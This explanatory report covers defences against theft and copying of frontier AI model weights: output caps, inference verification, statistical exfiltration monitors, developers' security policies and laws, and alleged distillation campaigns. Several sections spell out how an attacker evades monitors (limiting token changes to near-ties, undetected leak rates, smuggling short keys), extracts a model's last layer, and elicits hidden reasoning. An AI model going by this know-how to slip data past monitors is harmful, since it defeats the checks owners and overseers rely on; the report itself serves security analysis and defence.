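An owner can compress answers before they leave the server, which lowers the cap needed to serve customers. Redwood Research proposed running a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on both the inner server, whose output is capped, and an outer server. The inner server sends only the information that the weaker model could not have predicted, and the outer server reconstructs the answer for the customer.

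In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small model tuned to the topic to compress real chat answers to about a tenth of their original size without changing a word. They compressed solutions to competition maths problems to under 4 per cent by first asking the large model to rewrite them as briefly as possible. If all answers shrank that much, a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day could cap its daily output at 40 gigabytes. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take at least 25 days instead of one.

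Picking the most compressible version of an answer changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. But the team did not check whether the shorter answers were as clear, and a customer may want the explanation that the rewriting removed.

The same paper tests a far tighter limit of ten bits per answer. A small model drafts an answer and sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and only the large model's replies count towards the limit. On problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, the small model corrected 23 to 72 per cent of its answers on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

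The small model could achieve much of this gain without the large model. When it answered its own questions, it did almost as well on most of the tests and better on competition maths. The large model was also given the correct answer before it replied, which would not happen in ordinary use. Ten bits are therefore far from replacing a full answer.

### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

A cap limits how much data can leave the server but doesn't detect tampering with that data. Inference verification checks for tampering by re-running a sample of answers on a trusted machine.

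The method relies on the way the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, using random numbers calculated from a starting value called the seed. The same probabilities and seed should always produce the same token. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens. The text may still read naturally, so a filter that looks for odd wording can miss the change, but the tokens no longer match the ones the seed should produce.

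In the system Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025, the gateway between the server and its customers records every request, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log and runs it through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, it compares the token the customer received with the one the seed should have produced. Security staff then investigate large differences.

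Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it token by token, because the verification server reads the finished answer in one pass and calculates what each token should have been, given the text before it. The server can also check just a small random sample of answers. At two kilobytes an answer, a service that sends a terabyte a day sends 500 million answers. If 1 per cent of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 will include about 1,000 that do.

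If the thief can predict which answers the owner will check, they will send data only through the others. The system also fails if the thief controls the verification server or the log, or can send data some other way, such as through the timing of messages. The verification server holds another copy of the weights, so it needs strong protection too. But because it serves no customers, the owner can cut it off from almost everything else.

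### Why honest reruns differ

An honest server often doesn't produce exactly the same answer each time from the same seed, which makes the comparison harder. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

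An AI chip performs billions of such additions, and their order can depend on how many requests it is processing together. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison (2025), concludes that this changing load is the main reason identical requests get different answers. The differences in the sums are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. The model then generates every later token from a different text.

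*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by He in which the same request, sent to a model 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token. Replay avoids most of this divergence because it checks each token against the text the customer received. With replay and a shared seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens match.

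He also showed that software can fix the order of the additions. A verifier could then require an exact match on identical machines. But large services use several types of chip and different software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary. A mathematical proof that the server ran the right model would remove the need for statistics, but one system they cite takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with seven billion weights.

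A thief can hide some data in the output differences that occur without tampering. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much data a thief could send using only tokens that their check would accept. For a model with 30 billion weights, they kept this amount below 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with a false-positive rate under 1 per cent. At that limit, a one-day theft would take more than 200 days.

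That 200-fold slowdown applies to a thief who could otherwise fill all of the outgoing traffic with stolen data. The slowdown is about 20-fold for a thief who could use only a tenth of the traffic to begin with, as in the theft-time estimate. But the calculation is deliberately pessimistic for the owner, and a real thief would probably get less data out.

Verification can also detect faults as well as theft. Karvonen and colleagues point to a bug at Anthropic that made a model's answers worse for weeks before anyone found it. Their check needed only 300 tokens to detect that a server was running a lower-precision version of a model.

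### Adding up evidence from many answers

A patient thief can change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. The owner then has to combine evidence from many answers, which makes false alarms more likely. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 answers is about 92 per cent.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this with a running score. The score starts at 1, rises with each answer that has a suspicious mismatch and falls with each answer that doesn't. A mismatch is more suspicious if the leading tokens were far from tied in the replay, because rounding is then unlikely to explain it.

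For example, suppose one honest answer in five contains a suspicious mismatch. The monitor multiplies the score by 2.6 after such an answer and by 0.6 after any other. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a compromised server produces suspicious mismatches in half of its answers, the score will typically pass 200 after about 24 answers. The real monitor adjusts the multipliers as it goes and averages seven scores that use different definitions of a suspicious mismatch.

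The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent for the possibility that their sample of honest answers understated the normal rate of mismatches, so the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

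This bound holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used to set up the monitor. New software, different chips or a change in what customers ask can break it, so the owner has to recalibrate the monitor after such changes. The server must also be uncompromised during calibration, or the monitor will treat any theft already under way as normal traffic.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open-weight models against two attackers. Only the stronger one knew the random numbers that the seed produced, so it could limit its changes to near-ties, where honest servers also produce mismatches. It tried three rates of theft.

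| Model | Honest answers with any mismatch | Median answers before alarm, weaker attacker | Runs with an alarm within 250 answers, stronger attacker (slowest to fastest theft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every run and raised no false alarms. For comparison, the researchers used Rinberg and colleagues' token labels and raised an alarm at the first token labelled dangerous. This rule missed the weaker attacker and flagged nearly every honest run. Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how to combine their labels, so the result mainly shows that a single token is a poor basis for an alarm.

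Against the stronger attacker, the monitor failed almost completely on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. On honest traffic, they had about three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the other two models. A tiny rounding difference may have a larger effect in these models because it can change which weights they use, but four models are too few to establish this. If this is the cause, many other large models could have the same weakness, because they use this design.

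The test conditions were also easier than those of a busy service. The server handled one request at a time, although changing load is a major source of honest mismatches. The 1,000 runs for each setting all drew on the same 250 answers, so they give little evidence of how results would vary with other traffic.

An owner can make the stronger attack harder by keeping the random numbers away from the server that holds the weights. For example, a separate machine could pick the tokens. Both attackers also relied on the API to return the probabilities of alternative tokens, which Anthropic's API does not do. Without those probabilities, a thief would need a slower method.

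The results also cast doubt on the theft-time estimate's assumption that a thief can use a tenth of the text, or about 3.6 bits per token. The weaker attacker sent only 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor still caught it within a few answers. Where verification is in place, a thief who wants a low chance of detection cannot expect to use such a high share.

The fastest theft that the monitor missed, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take more than three years to leak a one-terabyte model, even if the thief collected every answer. Compressing the model to a fourteenth of its size would cut this to about 85 days, so the owner still needs a cap and limits on the number of accounts.

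### Why small secrets stay exposed

Both defences work by slowing a theft down, which does not help if the secret is short. At 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected, an attacker could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in the test. Even the weaker attacker could have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits before the alarm, depending on the model, and many encryption keys are only 128 bits long.

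Such a key may be worth as much as the weights to an intruder who already has a copy of the encrypted file. Customers' private messages and many algorithmic insights are also short enough to leak this way. At 0.03 bits per token, a page of 3,000 characters would take about 800,000 tokens to leak, which a single account running a busy coding agent might receive in a day.

Distillation gets past both defences too, because it needs only the answers that an honest server gives.

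## What developers promise, what the law requires and how secure they are

Developers largely decide for themselves how many of these defences to build. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the protection they will add if they find them. None of the five frameworks below includes a promise to stop theft by a leading intelligence agency.

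| Developer and version | Thieves it says it can stop | What triggers stronger protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Most criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons, or automated AI research (about SL4, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry) |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None promised | AI that greatly speeds up AI research (about SL3) or does it almost unaided (about SL4), both as recommendations |
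| OpenAI, April 2025 | None named | "High" ability brings extra security controls; "Critical" ability halts development until OpenAI has defined stricter ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | None named | High risk limits access to a core team; critical risk halts development |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated thief without a state's backing | Nothing specific to theft |

AI Lab Watch, a site that compares companies' plans, criticizes DeepMind for giving no details that would make its security plans credible. Meta promised to prevent the theft of critical-risk models only as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable, and it would judge both itself.

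A company may take security measures it never promised, but it can also drop them without telling anyone. البوابة التقنية's *OpenAI تستنفر دفاعاتها السيبرانية خوفًا من تجسس الشركات الصينية* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, says OpenAI had moved much of its technology to computers without an internet connection, put biometric locks on some rooms and blocked every outside connection it had not explicitly approved. Insiders said the rules became stricter after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that OpenAI suspected was copied from its own. OpenAI said it was not reacting to any particular incident.

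### How Anthropic's promises narrowed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a change log that shows what the company has dropped. In October 2024, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation. Until May 2025, the only insiders excluded from its ASL-3 security standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That month, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and to all other sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

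Anthropic reasoned that the standard was meant to keep large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its limits, than through theft, and added that few employees could steal a model. However, once a single thief has published a model's weights, the developer can't fix the problem as it can fix a jailbreak.

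Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under the old policy, it had to pause development if it could not put the required protection in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which includes security at about SL4. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing protection and to fund ambitious security research.

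Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* treats the change as an example of competition taking priority over security. For theft, Anthropic's argument depends on how close its competitors are. Its extra protection achieves little if a spy agency can steal an equally good model from a rival with poor security. The protection matters more if Anthropic's model is clearly the best, because the agency would then have to target Anthropic to get it.

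Anthropic partly accepts this in its policy. It promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes a similar promise if every competitor that will soon match the model has strong protection. But leading companies are rarely sure what their rivals are about to release, so neither condition is easy to establish.

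Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the protection is adequate. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and at least 200 employees can read the full version. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also demand a review of any report, though the result may stay private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They assess the report's reasoning rather than trying to break in. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

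### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The code also tells them to keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights and to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit.

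Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show by other means that its protection is adequate. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

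California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

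Developers write the framework themselves, so they choose what the state can hold them to. Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53 and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticises this as making one submission for the law and another "for real". A company that put its most ambitious goals in the legal document would risk a penalty for missing them, so developers have a reason to promise less there.

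New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

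Reporting rules matter because thefts can easily stay secret. Under the European code, a developer must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. In California, the theft of weights counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury. A developer would therefore not have to report a theft under that provision if a spy agency copied its model and used it quietly. In both places, the duty also depends on the developer noticing the theft.

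### The ratings of December 2026

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a rating of its security, so outsiders depend on leaks and estimates. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or slightly below SL3, citing two unnamed people who described security assessments. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

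Neither company is known to have disputed the rating. Protothema reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment. A spokesperson described recent improvements, including strict limits on the computers used for development, according to ynet.

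Other estimates are similar. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some much further behind. These judgements may not be independent, because people in this small field talk to each other.

Anthropic's statements are better evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said no leading developer had reached the level required. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's policy already suggested a rating slightly below SL3. OpenAI has published no comparable list of exclusions, so the evidence for its rating depends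 more on the unnamed sources.

Without seeing the assessments, outsiders cannot tell who carried them out, when, which systems they covered, or whether the assessors tested the defences or only read about them. Coverage matters because a company can keep its newest model in a well-protected cluster and an older one on weaker servers, and a single grade would not show the difference. "Slightly below" SL3 could mean that the company lacks some paperwork or that it has a gap a criminal gang could use.

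### Delaying a model for security

Four days before the ratings became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next leading model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

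Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more research into similar clusters to protect its algorithmic insights. It is replacing some outside software with its own, which would reduce its exposure to attacks like those on Mercor and Mistral. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security projects, on top of dozens who had already moved. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, but even a well-funded developer apparently still had a lot of routine fixes to make.

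Earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing also disclosed a delay of more than a month to strengthen protection against theft, possibly the one described above. Anthropic warned in the filing that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is short compared with the years that Thiergart's task force expects developers to need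 to reach SL5.

### What companies can do without intelligence agencies

Thiergart thinks companies can reach SL4 without a joint effort with government, but not SL5. Governments know which methods foreign spies are using, have long experience of vetting staff, and can put pressure on suppliers in ways a single company can't. Rosen similarly argues for giving AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

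Data centre buildings and equipment may be the hardest part of security for a developer to fix alone. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, visited a large data centre with former special forces soldiers and interviewed officials and operators. Its 2025 report, described in TIME's *Exclusive Report*, warns that some sites under construction may be impossible to upgrade later, and that many of their critical parts come mostly or only from China. The firm also heard that attackers had stolen intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. It didn't name the company or say what they took, so the case is hard to check.

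Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes further and argues that the country should treat the leading developers as strategic national assets. He describes the opposing view, common among the companies and their lobbyists, that they already have every reason to protect their models and that heavy rules would only slow them down. A developer loses a great deal if someone steals its model, but it doesn't bear most of the harm if the thief uses the model for a cyberattack on somebody else, so it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

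Other objections to government involvement are stronger. A system built on security clearances could shut out the industry's many foreign engineers. Thiergart also doubts that companies could persuade their engineers to move to remote, guarded sites beside the data centres. An agency that helps protect a developer's systems learns where they are weak, and it may want to use the models itself, with little public scrutiny. Agencies also lose secrets, as when Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a large number of classified files from the National Security Agency (NSA) before 2013.

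Government can also inspect companies' defences without running them. Amodei wants companies to assess their security before they train a new leading model, with compulsory outside tests and regulators who can block training if the risk is unacceptable. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Thiergart suggests rewarding developers that reach a given level of security, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules, and would have intelligence agencies test their defences.

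Developers can reach SL3 mostly with existing products and their own engineers, so a lack of secret government help can't explain a rating below that level. The main obstacles are the cost, the staff time and the slower research, and a regulator could require developers to accept all three without having access to the weights. The case for help from intelligence agencies is much stronger at SL5, where a company has to defend against methods it may never have heard of.

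## Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without getting past any of these protections, by becoming a customer, or posing as one, and collecting the model's answers. The copier can then use the answers to calculate the model's weights, which is called model extraction, or to train another model, which is called distillation. Researchers have extracted simple models and small parts of large ones, while distillation is a routine way to build a model.

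### Recovering weights

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues made near-perfect copies of models on services run by Amazon and BigML. Some were simple models such as logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and convert the sum into a probability. The services returned precise probabilities, which anyone could convert back into the sum, so each answer gave one equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with three inputs has four unknowns, so four suitable requests are enough to find them all. Copying one model on Amazon's service took 650 requests.

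A service can round the probabilities or return only the predicted category. Tramèr and colleagues found that this made copying harder, but they could still copy some models by sending many more requests.

A large language model has many layers with more complicated operations between them, which makes the equations far too complex to solve this way. The last layer is an exception because it computes each token's score as a weighted sum of internal numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20.

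Ada computes scores for about 50,000 tokens from an internal list of 1,024 numbers. Because all the scores depend on the same list, an attacker can use the scores from a few thousand prompts to work out both the length of the list and the weights of the layer. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team found the length of the list and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder, mainly by limiting what customers could learn about the scores.

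The rest of each model stayed secret. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and an internal list of 16,000 numbers, the last layer holds 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 per cent of the total. The attack also recovers that layer only in scrambled form, since many different sets of weights would produce the same scores. It cannot continue to the earlier layers, because customers never see those layers' outputs directly.

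### How distillation works

The distiller sends a large set of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and discards the poor answers. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. For each token, the training program penalises the student by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's next token. A token given a probability of 90 per cent adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one given 10 per cent adds 2.3. Training lowers the total penalty, so the student gradually learns to write like the teacher.

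The teacher can also write new tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's own answers so that the student can learn from the grades by reinforcement learning. Neither use requires the student to copy any of the teacher's sentences.

In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. This is according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive request could be used repeatedly.

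Distillation transfers style and specific skills better than general ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but more careful tests showed that the small models had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks their training examples did not cover. A model that already has broad knowledge from pre-training can gain much more, because the examples only have to teach it how to use that knowledge.

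Visible reasoning helps a distiller a great deal. Recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which shows the student how to break up a problem, check a result and go back after a mistake. A distiller that sees only the final answer to a maths problem may get a single number to train on. Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 examples that included the reasoning, and its score on a competition maths test rose from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent. Training on examples with wrong final answers lowered performance by only about 3 percentage points, but shuffling the steps lowered it much more. A distiller that can't obtain the real reasoning may therefore benefit from a rough reconstruction.

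### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

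MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. Both wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges. It asked Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning that might have led to completed answers.

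DeepSeek's 150,000 examples were less than 1 per cent of the total, but researchers have fine-tuned a highly capable model with only 1,000. The size of a campaign is therefore a poor guide to how much the distiller gained from it.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of the computer systems behind them, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff and found that MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans. This is fairly specific evidence about who sent the requests, though outsiders cannot inspect the logs. There is much less evidence of how the companies used the answers. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site,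 reported the accusation.

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* places the campaign between 22 April and 5 June. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that Alibaba had no comment.

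OpenAI made its first detailed complaint, about DeepSeek, in a February memo to a House committee. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI also said that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

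A second OpenAI complaint was about hidden reasoning, which OpenAI encrypts and withholds from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes requests designed to make its models reproduce this reasoning in readable form. The operators did not break the encryption or get into a database. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI later found related activity among more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

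OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded. The article also reports Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

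| Accused | Alleged requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Anthropic, February) | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba (Anthropic, June) | 28.8 million in 45 days | Almost 25,000 | About 26 a day |
| Moonshot (Anthropic, September) | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 a day |
| People linked to Moonshot, and perhaps others (OpenAI, September) | 16,000 in 2 days | Over 4,000 | About 2 a day |

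### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), publicly backed the developers. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

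That goes well beyond what the developers' account records can show. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and the skills they say each company copied, but do not explain how they know what went into training.

Some of the details are also doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek released later versions of its models, but it could not have distilled GPT-5 by mid-2025. Moonshot's list even includes an open-weight model, GPT-oss-20b. These problems don't refute the main accusation, for which Anthropic and OpenAI have their own evidence, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of any particular model.

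China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique and accused Washington of double standards, since American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose article Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

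### Identity checks, rate limits and linked accounts

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for the programmes that fraudsters used most, which serve students, security researchers and start-ups. Honest applicants to these programmes must now provide more proof of identity, and some may not have the documents. The checks also do little to stop resellers that sign up with real customers' details.

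Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send, are a weak defence. Accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign averaged 26 requests a day, as the table shows. A programmer can easily send that many, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop much ordinary work. Some of the accounts were probably far busier than average. A limit would have slowed those, but the operators could have made up for it by adding accounts.

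Developers therefore look for accounts that act together. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. The three agencies also advise providers to watch for accounts that are active day and night without pause, and for new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

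A company that runs coding agents overnight from a shared template may show several of these signs. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 50 million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and about 50,000 honest ones. Anthropic's February announcement gives no false-positive rate for its detectors, so it is unclear how many honest customers they affect.

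Distillers also spread their requests over several providers, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about such attempts, but Anthropic has told Congress that antitrust rules make sharing between competitors harder.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many providers hide the model's full reasoning and show customers only a summary or the answer. This deprives distillers of the most useful training material, but they can still ask the model to explain each answer, as DeepSeek allegedly did. Attempts to get OpenAI's encrypted reasoning show how much distillers want the full version.

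Technical fixes have stopped some of these attempts. In early July, independent researchers obtained hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They found that the same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers had found a flaw at OpenAI that exposed reasoning.

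This secrecy also affects customers, who find it harder to tell from a summary alone why an answer went wrong or whether the model took a shortcut. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's newer safeguards also restrict changes to the conversation history. Programmers may have honest reasons to make such changes, such as correcting an error or shortening a long conversation to save money.

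### Answers that teach less

A provider can also let a suspected distiller continue but give it less useful answers. The three agencies recommend subtle changes, such as shallower reasoning, inconsistent style or different routes to the same correct result. Providers can send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The distiller may then spend months training on poor data, whereas if it were banned, it would know to open new accounts. However, the agencies say that Chinese companies already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

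Some researchers change how the teacher picks its tokens. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) favours tokens that are likely to mislead a student but remain plausible for the teacher. Students trained on the resulting reasoning did considerably worse at maths than students trained on ordinary samples. Stronger changes also lowered the teacher's own accuracy, so a provider that applied them to every user would be selling a worse model. The provider can instead add a watermark that survives distillation, which may help to prove copying but doesn't prevent it.

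If the provider applies changes only to suspects, most customers lose nothing, but an innocent suspect may lose a lot. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal, but one whose answers have quietly become worse may use them in a product or a medical study without ever learning why the results are poor. Secret changes are therefore hard to justify on evidence as weak as round-the-clock use. Changes that keep every answer correct and only make its style less consistent are easier to defend.

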